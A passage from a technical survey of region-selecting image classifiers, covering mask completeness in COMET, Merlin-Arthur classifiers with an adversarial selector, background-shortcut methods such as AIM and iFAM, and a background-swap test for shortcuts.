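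A soft mask does not resolve this conflict. A mask value of 0.29 across the whole large dog would meet the 10% target, but the hidden part would still show the dog at 71% strength, and the detector would probably recognise it. Varying the cap between images, as P2P does, would help, but P2P stops as soon as the predictor is confident. A complete mask would need a rule that stops only when the hidden part no longer reveals the class.

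### What complete masks would have to include

Completeness concerns information about the label, some of which is outside the object. If ducks in the dataset are usually on water, hiding the pond hides a clue to the label, so a complete mask has to show the pond too. Zhang and colleagues assume that the background is only noise, but their own losses on ImageNet-9 suggest that it isn't.

The outline of the mask can also reveal the class. A network can recognise some objects, such as the sunglasses in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments, by the shape of the hole, so the rest of the image is still informative after the object is cut out along its edges. A complete mask for these classes would need a larger and less distinctive shape. Crates and pizzas fill most of the photograph, so the shape of the hole reveals little about them. COMET's frozen detector never trains on holes, so it cannot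 learn which classes their shapes indicate and does not penalise tight outlines. This helps COMET produce masks that look right, but they are not complete in the sense of the proof.

### How the detector is meant to break interlocking

COMET's detector is also meant to counter interlocking, in which the predictor has adapted to a poor region and its loss no longer rewards the selector for finding a better one. The detector has not adapted to the selector's choices, so if the selector shows the pond and hides the duck, the detector recognises the duck in the hidden part and the selector's loss rises.

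The ImageNet-9 losses that Zhang and colleagues measured can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose the predictor has fitted the background, and let the predictor that fitted the foreground stand in for the detector. Ignoring the area penalty, switching from background to foreground changes the selector's loss as follows:

- The predictor's loss rises from 0.0080 to 0.0298, an increase of 0.022.
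- The detector's loss on the hidden part rises from 0.0027 to 0.0320. Multiplied by 5, this lowers the selector's loss by 0.147.

The switch therefore helps even before the predictor adapts, as it would for any value of a above about 0.74. Once the selector shows the foreground, the predictor learns to use it, and switching back would help neither network.

This works only if the detector recognises the better region. A detector trained on whole photographs may have learned to identify ducks by the water. It would then fail to recognise a duck without its pond, and its loss would train the selector to keep selecting the pond.

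### Ablations and the flower test

Zhang and colleagues tested what the detector contributes by removing or changing it. Agreement between masks and annotated objects was highest at a = 5 and fell sharply at a = 0. They take the low accuracy of joint training without the detector as a sign of interlocking. The detector clearly helps, but the experiment does not show how, because removing it takes away both the pressure to cover all the evidence and the protection against interlocking. Losing either could explain the worse masks.

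They also tried a detector that trains on the hidden parts, much like the complement predictor in the three-player game:

| | Frozen detector | Trainable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotated objects, ImageNet-9 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-9 | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy, NICO++ (60 classes) | 56.5% | 58.4% |

Zhang and colleagues prefer the frozen version because a trainable detector can fit noise in the hidden parts and lose its ability to recognise objects. But the accuracy results are mixed, and the proof supports the trainable version better, since a network that trains on hidden parts is more likely to give correct probabilities for them. The frozen detector localises better, perhaps partly because it cannot learn from outlines and other subtle clues.

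Freezing is more clearly necessary when one network both classifies the whole input and checks the hidden part. Jung and colleagues report that when they trained their classifier together with the selector, the classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15 points within two epochs, probably because the classifier could reduce the penalty on hidden tiles by becoming worse at recognising cancer in them.

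The most direct test of coverage uses an8Flower, a set of artificial plant images. Each class has one of six colours on either the flower or the stem, and the other part is green. A few coloured pixels are enough to identify the class, so a selector trained only for sufficiency would have no reason to show the whole coloured part. The score is based on intersection over union, the area shared by the mask and the coloured part divided by the area they cover together. A mask that shows half of the coloured part and nothing else has a value of 50%. Zhang and colleagues vary the threshold that turns the soft map into a mask and report the area under the resulting curve:

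| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| COMET | 72.5 |
| COMET with a vision transformer | 69.5 |
| B-cos | 39.2 |
| RT-Saliency | 25.3 |
| Score-CAM | 17.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.7 |
| DiET | 11.6 |
| COMET trained on random labels | 5.8 |

A B-cos network's output can be written as a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The coloured parts were just as conspicuous when the labels were random, yet the score was low, which shows that COMET does not simply mark whatever stands out.

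COMET covers the coloured part much better than the other methods, but the comparison leaves out REAL-X, RB-AEM and COMET without its detector, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the detector. The images are also unusually simple, with one known region that determines the class. Even here, the annotated region is not quite complete. If a mask covers only a red flower, the green stem outside the mask still shows that the colour must be on the flower. With twelve equally common classes, this rules out six, so the part outside the mask contains 1 bit of information about the class.

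Results on photographs suggest that the parts COMET hides remain informative. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks on ImageNet-9, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.1% for the normal masks. If the hidden parts had carried no information, accuracy would have been about 11%. One reason is that the masks are soft, so inverting them dims the selected regions without removing them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt used a different predictor and the loss from the released code, so the published version could behave differently.

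A developer can measure completeness directly by training a new classifier on the hidden parts of the training images, with binary masks and a constant fill. Apart from sampling error, the information left in the hidden parts is at least H(Y) minus this classifier's cross-entropy on test images. With nine equally common classes, H(Y) is about 2.2 nats, so a cross-entropy of 1.5 would mean that at least 0.7 nats remain. A second classifier trained on the masks alone shows how well their shapes predict the class. If it does nearly as well as the first, the leftover information may come from the mask's shape, in which case enlarging the mask along the object's edges will not remove it.

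## Training against a selector that tries to mislead

COMET's third network takes as input the part of the image that the selector hides. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a second selector, which is trained to make the predictor choose a wrong class.

The names come from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a verifier checks evidence from a prover it cannot trust. Arthur is the predictor, Merlin is the ordinary selector, and Morgana is the misleading one. Both selectors take the whole image as input and can show Arthur the same number of pixels. Arthur receives a masked image with no indication of which selector produced it, and can output "don't know" instead of a class. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are needed to classify images.

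### Why a private code stops working

Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then always be right, although neither patch has anything to do with the class. L2X's one-pixel masks also encoded the class in this way.

Morgana can send the same signals. Given a photograph of a boat, it shows the sky, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can avoid this error by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin can't get a correct answer by showing them either. Merlin has to show a region such as the boat's hull, which Morgana cannot find in a photograph of an island.

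The control-flow code in the three-coins example fails for the same reason. The selector showed whichever of coins a and b applied and hid coin c. Morgana can show the coin that doesn't apply, which matches the label only half the time, so Arthur can no longer rely on a single coin. Merlin then has to show c as well, if the size limit allows it.

### Completeness and soundness

Wäldchen and colleagues measure two rates on test images:

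- Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's mask.
- Soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class from Morgana's mask. "Don't know" counts as a success.

Completeness here is unrelated to what Zhang and colleagues call completeness, which concerns the hidden part of the image. Merlin can reach 100% completeness by showing only a dog's head, even if the hidden body would also identify the dog.

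Completeness and soundness both have to be high. The sea-and-sky code has a completeness of 100% but a soundness of 0%, while an Arthur that always answers "don't know" has a completeness of 0% and a soundness of 100%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the precision of what Merlin shows. If Merlin shows a patch in a duck photograph, and 90% of all photographs with exactly that patch in that position are of ducks, the patch has a precision of 90%. This includes photographs where Merlin would have shown something else, so using a patch as a code for a class does not raise its precision. The sea patch has a precision of 50%.

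High completeness and soundness do not always mean high precision. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. In class A, six images each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six fruits. In class B, six images each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two images with six objects, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7. But each fish appears in one image of each class, so the precision of a fish as a feature is only 50%.

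They call this asymmetric feature correlation. The fish are spread over many images in one class and concentrated in a single image in the other, so Morgana has few opportunities to use them. For a set F of features and one feature z in it, they compare two probabilities:

κ(z, F) = P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F) / P(x contains z | x is in Merlin's class and contains something from F).

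For each fish, this ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. The dataset's κ is the highest average the ratio can reach for any class and any set F, using the worst feature in each image.

The theorem assumes that there are two classes and that the image fully determines the label. It does not require the networks to be optimal or the features to be independent. If ε_c and ε_s are the error rates for completeness and soundness, each taken from the class where it is worse, then

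average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α is Morgana's relative success rate, the lower of two ratios, one for each class. The ratio for a class is based on the features that Merlin successfully uses for that class. It is how often Morgana convinces Arthur of the wrong class on images of the other class that contain one of these features, divided by how often Merlin convinces Arthur of the right class on images that contain such features.

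Suppose the classes are equally common, ε_c is 5% and ε_s is 2%. The guaranteed information about the label is H(Y) minus the binary entropy of the precision.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 78% | 0.23 bits |
| 49 | 44% | None |

In the first row, the visible pixels leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the label, which also limits how much the selector's choice could add. In the second row, making one class nine times as common as the other would lower the precision to 74%. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, with 1,000 test images per class, adds 4.7 percentage points to both error rates and lowers the first row's precision from 93% to 83%.

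Neither κ nor α is known for real photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of different features Merlin could show in one image. If Merlin shows one square of a 7 by 7 grid, the limit is 49, which is too high to guarantee anything in this example. If it shows nine squares, the limit is about two billion.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives a different reason not to worry about κ. To exploit it, Merlin and Arthur would have to find a suitable set of features, and Wäldchen proves that finding the most deceptive set is NP-hard. Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive choice, where m is the number of possible features. This is weak reassurance, because the factor is only about 15 for two billion features, ignoring constants, and the proof concerns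 the hardest datasets rather than typical photographs. Wäldchen warns that deceptive selection could still happen.

### Training the three networks

If A_y is the probability that Arthur gives the true class and A_0 the probability of "don't know", the two losses are

L_Merlin = −ln A_y, L_Morgana = −ln(A_y + A_0).

Suppose Morgana masks a duck photograph and Arthur outputs 0.2 for duck, 0.7 for "don't know" and 0.1 for goose. The second loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If Arthur instead outputs 0.8 for goose, it is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Arthur minimises (1 − γ)L_Merlin + γL_Morgana, where γ sets the weight on soundness. Training goes as follows:

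1. Train Arthur on whole images.
2. For each batch, let Merlin and Morgana each produce a mask that shows at most k pixels.
3. Update Arthur on both sets of masked images.
4. Update Merlin to lower L_Merlin and Morgana to raise L_Morgana.
5. After each pass through the data, train Arthur on whole images again, then return to step 2.

Merlin and Morgana can be U-Nets, networks that output one value per pixel. The program shows the k pixels with the highest values and ignores this rounding when it computes the selectors' gradients. Alternatively, an optimiser can search for each image's mask separately, which makes step 4 unnecessary. Wäldchen and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm with up to 200 steps per mask.

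An optimised Merlin needs the true class because L_Merlin contains it, so its completeness does not measure the accuracy we could expect on new images with unknown labels. A usable classifier requires Merlin to be a network that receives only the image.

### Tests on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Morgana prevents encoding on the handwritten digits 1 to 5. They estimated how much the visible pixels reveal by finding other images that contain the same pixels, and compared this with Arthur's error rate. For example, the visible pixels might leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the digit while Arthur is wrong only 5% of the time. Fano's inequality, which links error rates to entropy, then limits Arthur's remaining uncertainty to at most 0.39 bits. At least 1.1 bits must therefore have come from Merlin's choice of pixels.

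When Merlin and Arthur were trained without Morgana, the error rate stayed low as the masks shrank, although the visible pixels carried less and less information about the digit. With Morgana and a soundness above 95%, the information from Merlin's choice of pixels fell to about zero, even for small masks. The error rate then rose for small masks, as it should when a few pixels are not enough to identify a digit. The pattern held over ten runs, both with optimised masks and with U-Nets.

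They also checked the theorem on two pairs of digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. They calculated the bound assuming that κ and 1/α are small, and it was always below the measured precision. It was close for large masks and much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The precision estimates are rough. In one example, only 13 images contained the same pixels as the selected part of a 4.

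A third test used census records, with Arthur seeing only one column of each. The task was to predict a person's sex, and Merlin's loss included a penalty for showing the "sex" column. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to predict sex from which column was shown. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the "sex" column despite the penalty. A higher penalty made Merlin stop showing it, but completeness then fell to 45%, close to chance.

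These records left out two columns strongly correlated with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, Merlin mostly showed the "relationship" column, and completeness was 71% even with the higher penalty. Morgana does not prevent this, because the column is informative about sex.

### From digits to photographs

In *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan trained the classifier to recognise photographs of house numbers that contain a 1. He writes that the masks highlighted the digit effectively, but gives no figure for their overlap with the annotated boxes.

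The largest tests are in *Neural Concept Verifier*, by Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025). They compared a version that selects pixels, using a ResNet-18 as Arthur and U-Nets as Merlin and Morgana, with a new version that selects concepts. In the table, the plain classifier is a ResNet-18 for the two synthetic CLEVR-Hans datasets and a ResNet-50 for the photographs.

| Dataset | Pixels shown | Plain classifier | Pixel version, completeness | Pixel version, soundness | Concept version, completeness |
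|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (3 classes) | 1,500 of 16,384 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (7 classes) | 1,500 of 16,384 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 32 of 1,024 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.0% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% |
| COCOLogic (10 classes) | 1,000 | 65.8% | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% |

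The pixel version works on rendered scenes of simple objects but fails on photographs. Its high soundness on photographs is not much evidence of success, because Arthur can avoid most wrong answers by saying "don't know". The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee there, because the precision it guarantees can never exceed the completeness.

The cause of the failure is unclear. The masks showed only 2% of each ImageNet photograph and 3% of each CIFAR-100 image, and Turan and colleagues do not report pixel results with larger masks or without Morgana. They also did not try patches or superpixels, which would give both selectors far fewer possible masks. A fairer test on photographs would use about 100 superpixels and show perhaps 30% of the image, as P2P does.

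For photographs, the concept version starts with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP scores how well the whole image matches each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin selects 32 of these scores and passes them to Arthur, which is now a small two-layer network. For the class "cowboy hat", the words Merlin chose most often included "fedora", "rodeo" and "boots".

This works much better, but it gives up the main advantage of selecting regions. CLIP processes every pixel, so no part of the photograph is excluded from the prediction, and a high score for "rodeo" may come from the background. Turan and colleagues also do not calculate the theorem's bound for these datasets. Two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores, so the precision cannot be estimated by counting matches, as it was for digits.

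When Arthur was trained without Morgana's loss, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. It recovered quickly once the loss had any weight. Soundness could fall this way even if Merlin and Arthur had not been using a code, because an Arthur that never trains on misleading selections is not trained to answer "don't know". Completeness hardly changed with the weight, which suggests that any code contributed little to accuracy.

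Adding Morgana also makes training slower. On a single GPU, the pixel version took about 1.3 days on CIFAR-100, where the plain classifier took half an hour, and 4 hours on COCOLogic, where the plain classifier took 50 minutes. On ImageNet it took about three days. Optimised masks would be slower still, because two masks at 200 steps each require about 400 passes through Arthur for every image. The concept version took only about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100 and 5 hours on ImageNet. These experiments all come from one group and its collaborators. Their project, described in Zuse Institute Berlin's *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, ended in March 2026.

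### Is Morgana strong enough?

A measured soundness of 99% means that the particular Morgana tested succeeded 1% of the time. If a better Morgana would succeed ten times as often, the true soundness is about 90%. Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana the same architecture and take this as a sign that α is close to 1, but they do not estimate α.

Even when Merlin and Morgana are equally capable networks, Morgana's task can be harder. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which images of one class are black except for a few pixels whose brightnesses add up to a fixed total. Merlin can find these pixels immediately. Each image of the other class contains the same pixels among many other bright ones, so Morgana would have to search for a subset with the right total, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur can therefore be 100% accurate and almost never misled, even though the pixels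 carry no information about the class. Real photographs are unlikely to be this extreme, but finding a misleading patch in a cluttered scene may well be harder than finding a helpful one.

Training can weaken Morgana too. Wäldchen and colleagues found that once Arthur could no longer be misled, Morgana's U-Net received little useful feedback and diverged. If Arthur later became vulnerable again, the network took a while to exploit this. They therefore also tried a hybrid, with a U-Net as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana, because an optimiser can find a weakness immediately. Giving each class its own U-Net made training less stable, although it was meant to make it more stable.

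For these reasons, the soundness recorded during training is not enough to judge a finished model. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor use their own Morgana. The auditor could freeze Merlin and Arthur, train several new Morganas, run a separate search on each test image, and count an image as a failure if any of these attacks succeeds. When there are few possible masks, the search can try them all, and α is then at least 1. For example, a 7 by 7 grid has only 1,225 masks that show one or two squares.

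## When the selected region is a background shortcut

None of the defences described so far stops a selector from choosing a region of water to identify a waterbird. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, the water is real evidence about the label, so the selector doesn't need to encode the label in its choice of region. The prediction does depend on the selected region, but water is not a sound reason for the label, and the model will probably misclassify a waterbird standing on a lawn.

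The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, both figures are 100%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines a group as a combination of label and misleading feature, which gives four groups here. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. On new images with the same 95% mix, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

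### Why the training loss cannot tell the bird from the water

Joint training minimises the cross-entropy on the training labels plus a penalty on the mask's size. Neither term depends on why a region predicts the label. In Waterbirds-100%, the bird and the background each determine the label, so a predictor fitted to either can reach a cross-entropy of zero. More training images of the same kind would not help training favour the bird, because the background would match the bird in those images too.

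If 5% of the images are exceptions and the classes are equally common, the background leaves −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats of uncertainty, and a predictor that recognises the birds can achieve a lower loss. But a large network can also lower the loss by memorising the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that once training has converged, the loss no longer separates the exceptions from the other images, but a fixed perturbation still does because it changes the predictions for exceptions far more often. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and rebalance the training set, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead gave 85.8%.

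Most remedies need labels that record whether each image contains the misleading feature. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require them. Two systems from 2025, AIM and iFAM, use only class labels. Anything that leads them to select the bird instead of the background must therefore come from images where the background doesn't match the class, from pretraining, or from assumptions built into the model.

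### When a smaller view favours the bird

AIM's training objective rewards predicting the training labels well from a small area. This is different from rewarding the choice of features that generalise best, but Alshami and colleagues base AIM on the conjecture that a model forced to select a few locations will choose those features.

Suppose the bird covers 15% of the image and gives a cross-entropy of 0.05, while a patch covering 2% is enough to tell water from land. The totals, with a sparsity weight λ, are:

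| Training set and λ | Show the bird | Show a patch of background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% match, λ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 95% match, λ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 100% match, λ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Selecting the bird works better in the first row because the exceptions make the background a worse predictor. With a stronger penalty, selecting the background works better, because water looks much the same everywhere, so a small patch is as informative as the whole lake. If the bill alone also covered 2% and identified the bird equally well, selecting it would work better than selecting the background in the first two rows. Without exceptions, the background is the better choice with either penalty.

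A selector that can keep only a small region tends to choose the object when the background often disagrees with the label and a small part of the object is enough to predict it. It tends to choose the background when the background almost always matches the label and has an easily recognised texture. The choice also depends on what the predictor learns first. In bird classification, for example, if the predictor first learns to rely on water, training rewards the selector for keeping the water, a problem called interlocking. Pretraining can help if the network already has good features for birds.

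### AIM

AIM adds a second pathway to an ordinary convolutional network. In ConvNeXt-tiny, one of the three networks tested, the image passes through four stages, which produce feature maps with 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells on each side. AIM starts at the coarsest map and works back towards the finer ones. At each stage ℓ that it uses, a small network computes a binary mask B_ℓ from the feature map S_ℓ(x), using the Gumbel-softmax method. A separate branch T_ℓ processes the features, and the mask then removes some of the cells:

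O_ℓ = T_ℓ(S_ℓ(x)) ⊙ B_ℓ.

The program enlarges each masked map to the size of the next finer one and adds the two, and the final classifier uses the sum. Each masked map also has its own classifier during training, so every mask has to keep enough information to predict the class. The total loss is the sum of the classifiers' cross-entropies and the annealed area penalties described earlier.

The table shows results from Alshami and colleagues for AIM with a 25% target. The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy, and the TravelingBirds figures are overall accuracy. In TravelingBirds, each of 200 species has its own type of background in training and a random one in testing.

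| Network | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 39.6% | 59.5% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with AIM | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 41.3% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 with AIM | 76.0% | 52.2% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-101 with AIM | 82.4% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

On Waterbirds-100%, AIM added 34 points to ConvNeXt and less than 2 to ResNet-101. The ResNet-50 result has a standard deviation of 9 points, and a version of AIM that stops one stage earlier scored slightly below the plain network. All the networks had the same images and labels, so limiting what a model sees is not enough to make it use the bird. The network's initial features probably matter, although the learning rates also differed. On Waterbirds-95%, a ResNet-50 trained with group labels reached 91.4%, far above the ResNet-50 with AIM.

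The ablations on Waterbirds-95% give another reason to doubt the conjecture. One comparison model ("bottom-up") masks each stage's output before passing it to the next stage, and its masks stayed fully open despite the area penalty.

| ConvNeXt-tiny | Area visible | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 100% | 81.6% ± 3.2 |
| Bottom-up masks, 25% target | 100% | 85.6% ± 4.2 |
| AIM without the area penalty | 71% | 89.5% ± 4.1 |
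| AIM, 25% target | 18% | 92.2% ± 1.2 |

About three quarters of AIM's gain was already present when the masks left 71% of the feature map visible. The results vary a lot between runs, but much of the improvement may come from the extra pathway and its classifiers rather than from masking out most of the feature map.

Alshami and colleagues measure localisation with the energy pointing game (EPG), the share of a heat map's total value that lies on the annotated bird. They apply it mainly to Grad-CAM heat maps, which are post-hoc estimates, rather than to AIM's own masks. Their user study also relied mainly on Grad-CAM heat maps, and its 107 participants preferred those from AIM in 70.7% of comparisons.

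EPG and accuracy do not always rise together. On Waterbirds-100%, one version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 77.1% while EPG stayed at 57.2%. In a series of tests on Waterbirds-95%, a version with a 35% target had worst-group accuracy 13 points higher than the plain network's, but EPG 18 points lower. The same settings gave an EPG of 71.7% in the main results and 45.8% in this series, so single localisation scores for AIM are unreliable. Lowering the target to 10% gave the best worst-group accuracy, 94.0%, and an EPG of 81%.

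### Are AIM's masks an explanation?

Alshami and colleagues describe AIM as inherently interpretable, with a "what you see causes what you get" relationship between features and predictions. This is true of the cells in the feature maps, because a cell that every mask removes contributes nothing to the final sum. But AIM masks late, so a visible cell over the bird can still contain information about the water, and the relationship does not hold for pixels.

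The merged mask can also be larger than the target. A location stays visible if any mask keeps it, so two masks that each keep 25% of the image can together show up to half of it.

The leak can be large even when the masks are perfect. In *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) masked Waterbirds images with the true outlines of the birds. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. They used a vision transformer, which mixes information between distant patches more freely than AIM's convolutional networks do, so the gap may be a different size for AIM. AIM's masks are useful for seeing where the classifier takes its features from, but they cannot rule out that the background affected the prediction.

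### iFAM

The same paper presents iFAM, the two-stage transformer mentioned earlier for its binary masks. Its first stage processes the whole image and selects regions. The second stage classifies the image with an attention mask that blocks every hidden patch in every layer.

The first stage comes from *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), a method that divides objects into parts without annotated parts. It learns K + 1 prototypes, one for each of K foreground parts and one for the background. Each patch has a feature vector z, and its weight for part k is

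a_k = exp(−‖z − p_k‖² + γ_k) / Σ_l exp(−‖z − p_l‖² + γ_l),

where p_k is the prototype and γ_k is random Gumbel noise. If a patch has squared distances of 1, 3 and 2 to the prototypes for head, wing and background, its weights without the noise are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. iFAM assigns it to the head and shows it to the second stage. The parts have no names in the model, but all classes share them, so a user can look at a few images and see what each one covers.

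Both stages train together on the class labels. Gradients from the second stage reach the first through the straight-through method. Further losses shape the parts:

- An orthogonality loss keeps the parts' feature vectors different from each other.
- An equivariance loss makes the parts move with the image when the program shifts, rotates or rescales it.
- A presence loss requires each part to appear somewhere in every batch, and the background to appear in every image.
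- An entropy loss pushes each patch towards a single part.
- A total variation loss favours connected regions over scattered patches.

The presence loss is based on the assumption that the background lies towards the edges of the image, and no term penalises the size of the selected area. The loss weights positions from 0 at the centre of the image to 0.5 at the middle of an edge and 1 at a corner, then takes the negative logarithm of the highest weighted background score. It can be zero if the background reaches a corner, but is at least 0.69 if the background reaches only the middle of an edge. This favours objects near the centre, which suits bird photographs. For chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues switched this term off because a collapsed lung need not be near the centre.

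During training, the program also drops each part with a probability of 0.3, so that the second stage can't depend on a single part. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% and MetaShift. In MetaShift's training images, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, but all the test images are indoors. iFAM starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images.

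| Model | Waterbirds-95% | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 62.1% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 88.5% | 72.6% |
| DINOv2, fully trained | 95.8% | 76.8% |
| PDiscoFormer (late masks), best K | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| iFAM, 1 part | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 97.0% | 78.8% |

On Waterbirds, DINOv2 without a mask does as well as iFAM with one part, so pretraining explains most of the advantage over older networks. The masks help more on MetaShift, where the best version of iFAM is 12 points ahead of DINOv2. They also help with finer distinctions, such as telling apart 200 bird species on unfamiliar backgrounds, where iFAM comes within three points of the early-masked transformer with supervised masks.

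The drop on MetaShift with eight parts is an example of a faithful but spurious selection. The second stage used only the selected regions, but some of those regions were poor evidence for the label. With two parts, one covered both cats and dogs, and the other covered objects that often appeared with them. With eight, more of the parts covered such objects.

Because the masks are faithful, a user can correct this without retraining. Removing one of the eight parts from every image, together with patches unusually far from their prototype, raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 83.0%. That is still below the 88.6% achieved with four parts, so choosing K well matters more. A developer cannot determine the right K from the class labels and needs some images with unusual backgrounds to find it.

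Some shortcuts lie inside the region that the selector should choose. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube. The tube runs into the chest, so a mask that correctly selects the lung can still include it. iFAM's AUROC was 92.1% on the full test set but 65.9% on images without this clue, where PDiscoFormer's was 48.1%. Removing one part raised iFAM's AUROC on these images to 69.0%.

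### Why ALIGN is a different kind of model

In *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues also train a masker and a classifier in alternation. Their system, ALIGN, gives the classifier the whole image, so it is not a region-selecting classifier. It uses the masker's soft mask only during training, in a loss that makes the classifier's Grad-CAM heat map resemble the mask.

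The masker's main loss is

(f_y(m ⊙ x) − f_y((1 − m) ⊙ x) − 1)²,

with further penalties for large or uneven masks. It is lowest when the classifier is certain of the true class from the visible part and gives it no probability from the hidden part. If the classifier has learned to use water, the best mask shows the water, and the next update trains the classifier to concentrate on it. Hong and colleagues prove that relying on the object reduces errors on new backgrounds, but the proof starts from a mask that already separates the object from the background.

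ALIGN and four other methods were trained on each of four photograph collections in turn and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate in eight of the twelve tests and less accurate than an ordinary classifier in the other four. Its average advantage over that classifier was 1.3 points. The collections differ in more than their backgrounds, so the tests do not show whether ALIGN removes background shortcuts.

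### A background-swap test

A developer can test for background shortcuts by changing the background and comparing both the masks and the predictions:

1. Cut the objects out of test photographs and paste each one onto two real scenes, one typical of its own class and one typical of another. Pasting in both cases keeps the effect of artificial edges the same. ImageNet-9 has ready-made versions of this kind, on which accuracy fell by 2.4 points for iFAM and 6.0 for DINOv2 when random backgrounds replaced ones from the same class.
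2. If there are no outlines, generate the images. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses generated dogs on snow or in jungle. The background matches the type of dog in 90% of training images, and the held-out images include all four combinations.
3. Run the frozen model and record the accuracy in each group. With 100 images in a group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so small gaps mean little.
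4. Compare the two masks for each object. Measure how much of each mask is on the object and how far the masks overlap.
5. Take the mask from one version, remove anything outside the object's outline, and apply it to both versions. The visible pixels are now identical, so a model with early, binary masks and a constant fill must give identical outputs. For a late-masking model like AIM, fix the masks at every stage. Any change in the output then shows how much the hidden background affects the prediction.

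Steps 3 and 4 can be read together:

| Mask after the swap | Prediction after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | Unchanged | The model uses the object |
| On the object | Changes | Hidden background reaches the predictor, or the mask now shows a less useful part |
| On the background | Changes to match it | The model uses a background shortcut |
| On the background | Unchanged | The selector recognises the object and encodes the class |

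Real masks often fall between these cases. When Aniraj and colleagues put birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, iFAM sometimes assigned background objects to bird parts. With eight parts, the intersection over union between its masks and the birds was 68.6%. Discarding the patches furthest from their prototypes raised this to 72.4%, but accuracy rose only from 86.2% to 86.9%. The extra background had mostly not affected the predictions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the masks included it.

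For a shortcut like the chest tube, the developer has to edit the tube out of the X-ray or collect images of untreated patients, because swapping the background is not enough.

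## Testing accuracy, localisation and fidelity

A background swap tests for one particular failure. Papers that propose a region-selecting model usually report more general scores for its accuracy, how well its masks match the annotated object, and how much its predictions depend on the marked pixels. COMET scored well on all three in its own paper, but Vandenhirtz and Vogt later concluded that its predictions do not depend on its masks. These findings conflict partly because each test can miss some failures.

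### Accuracy on masked images

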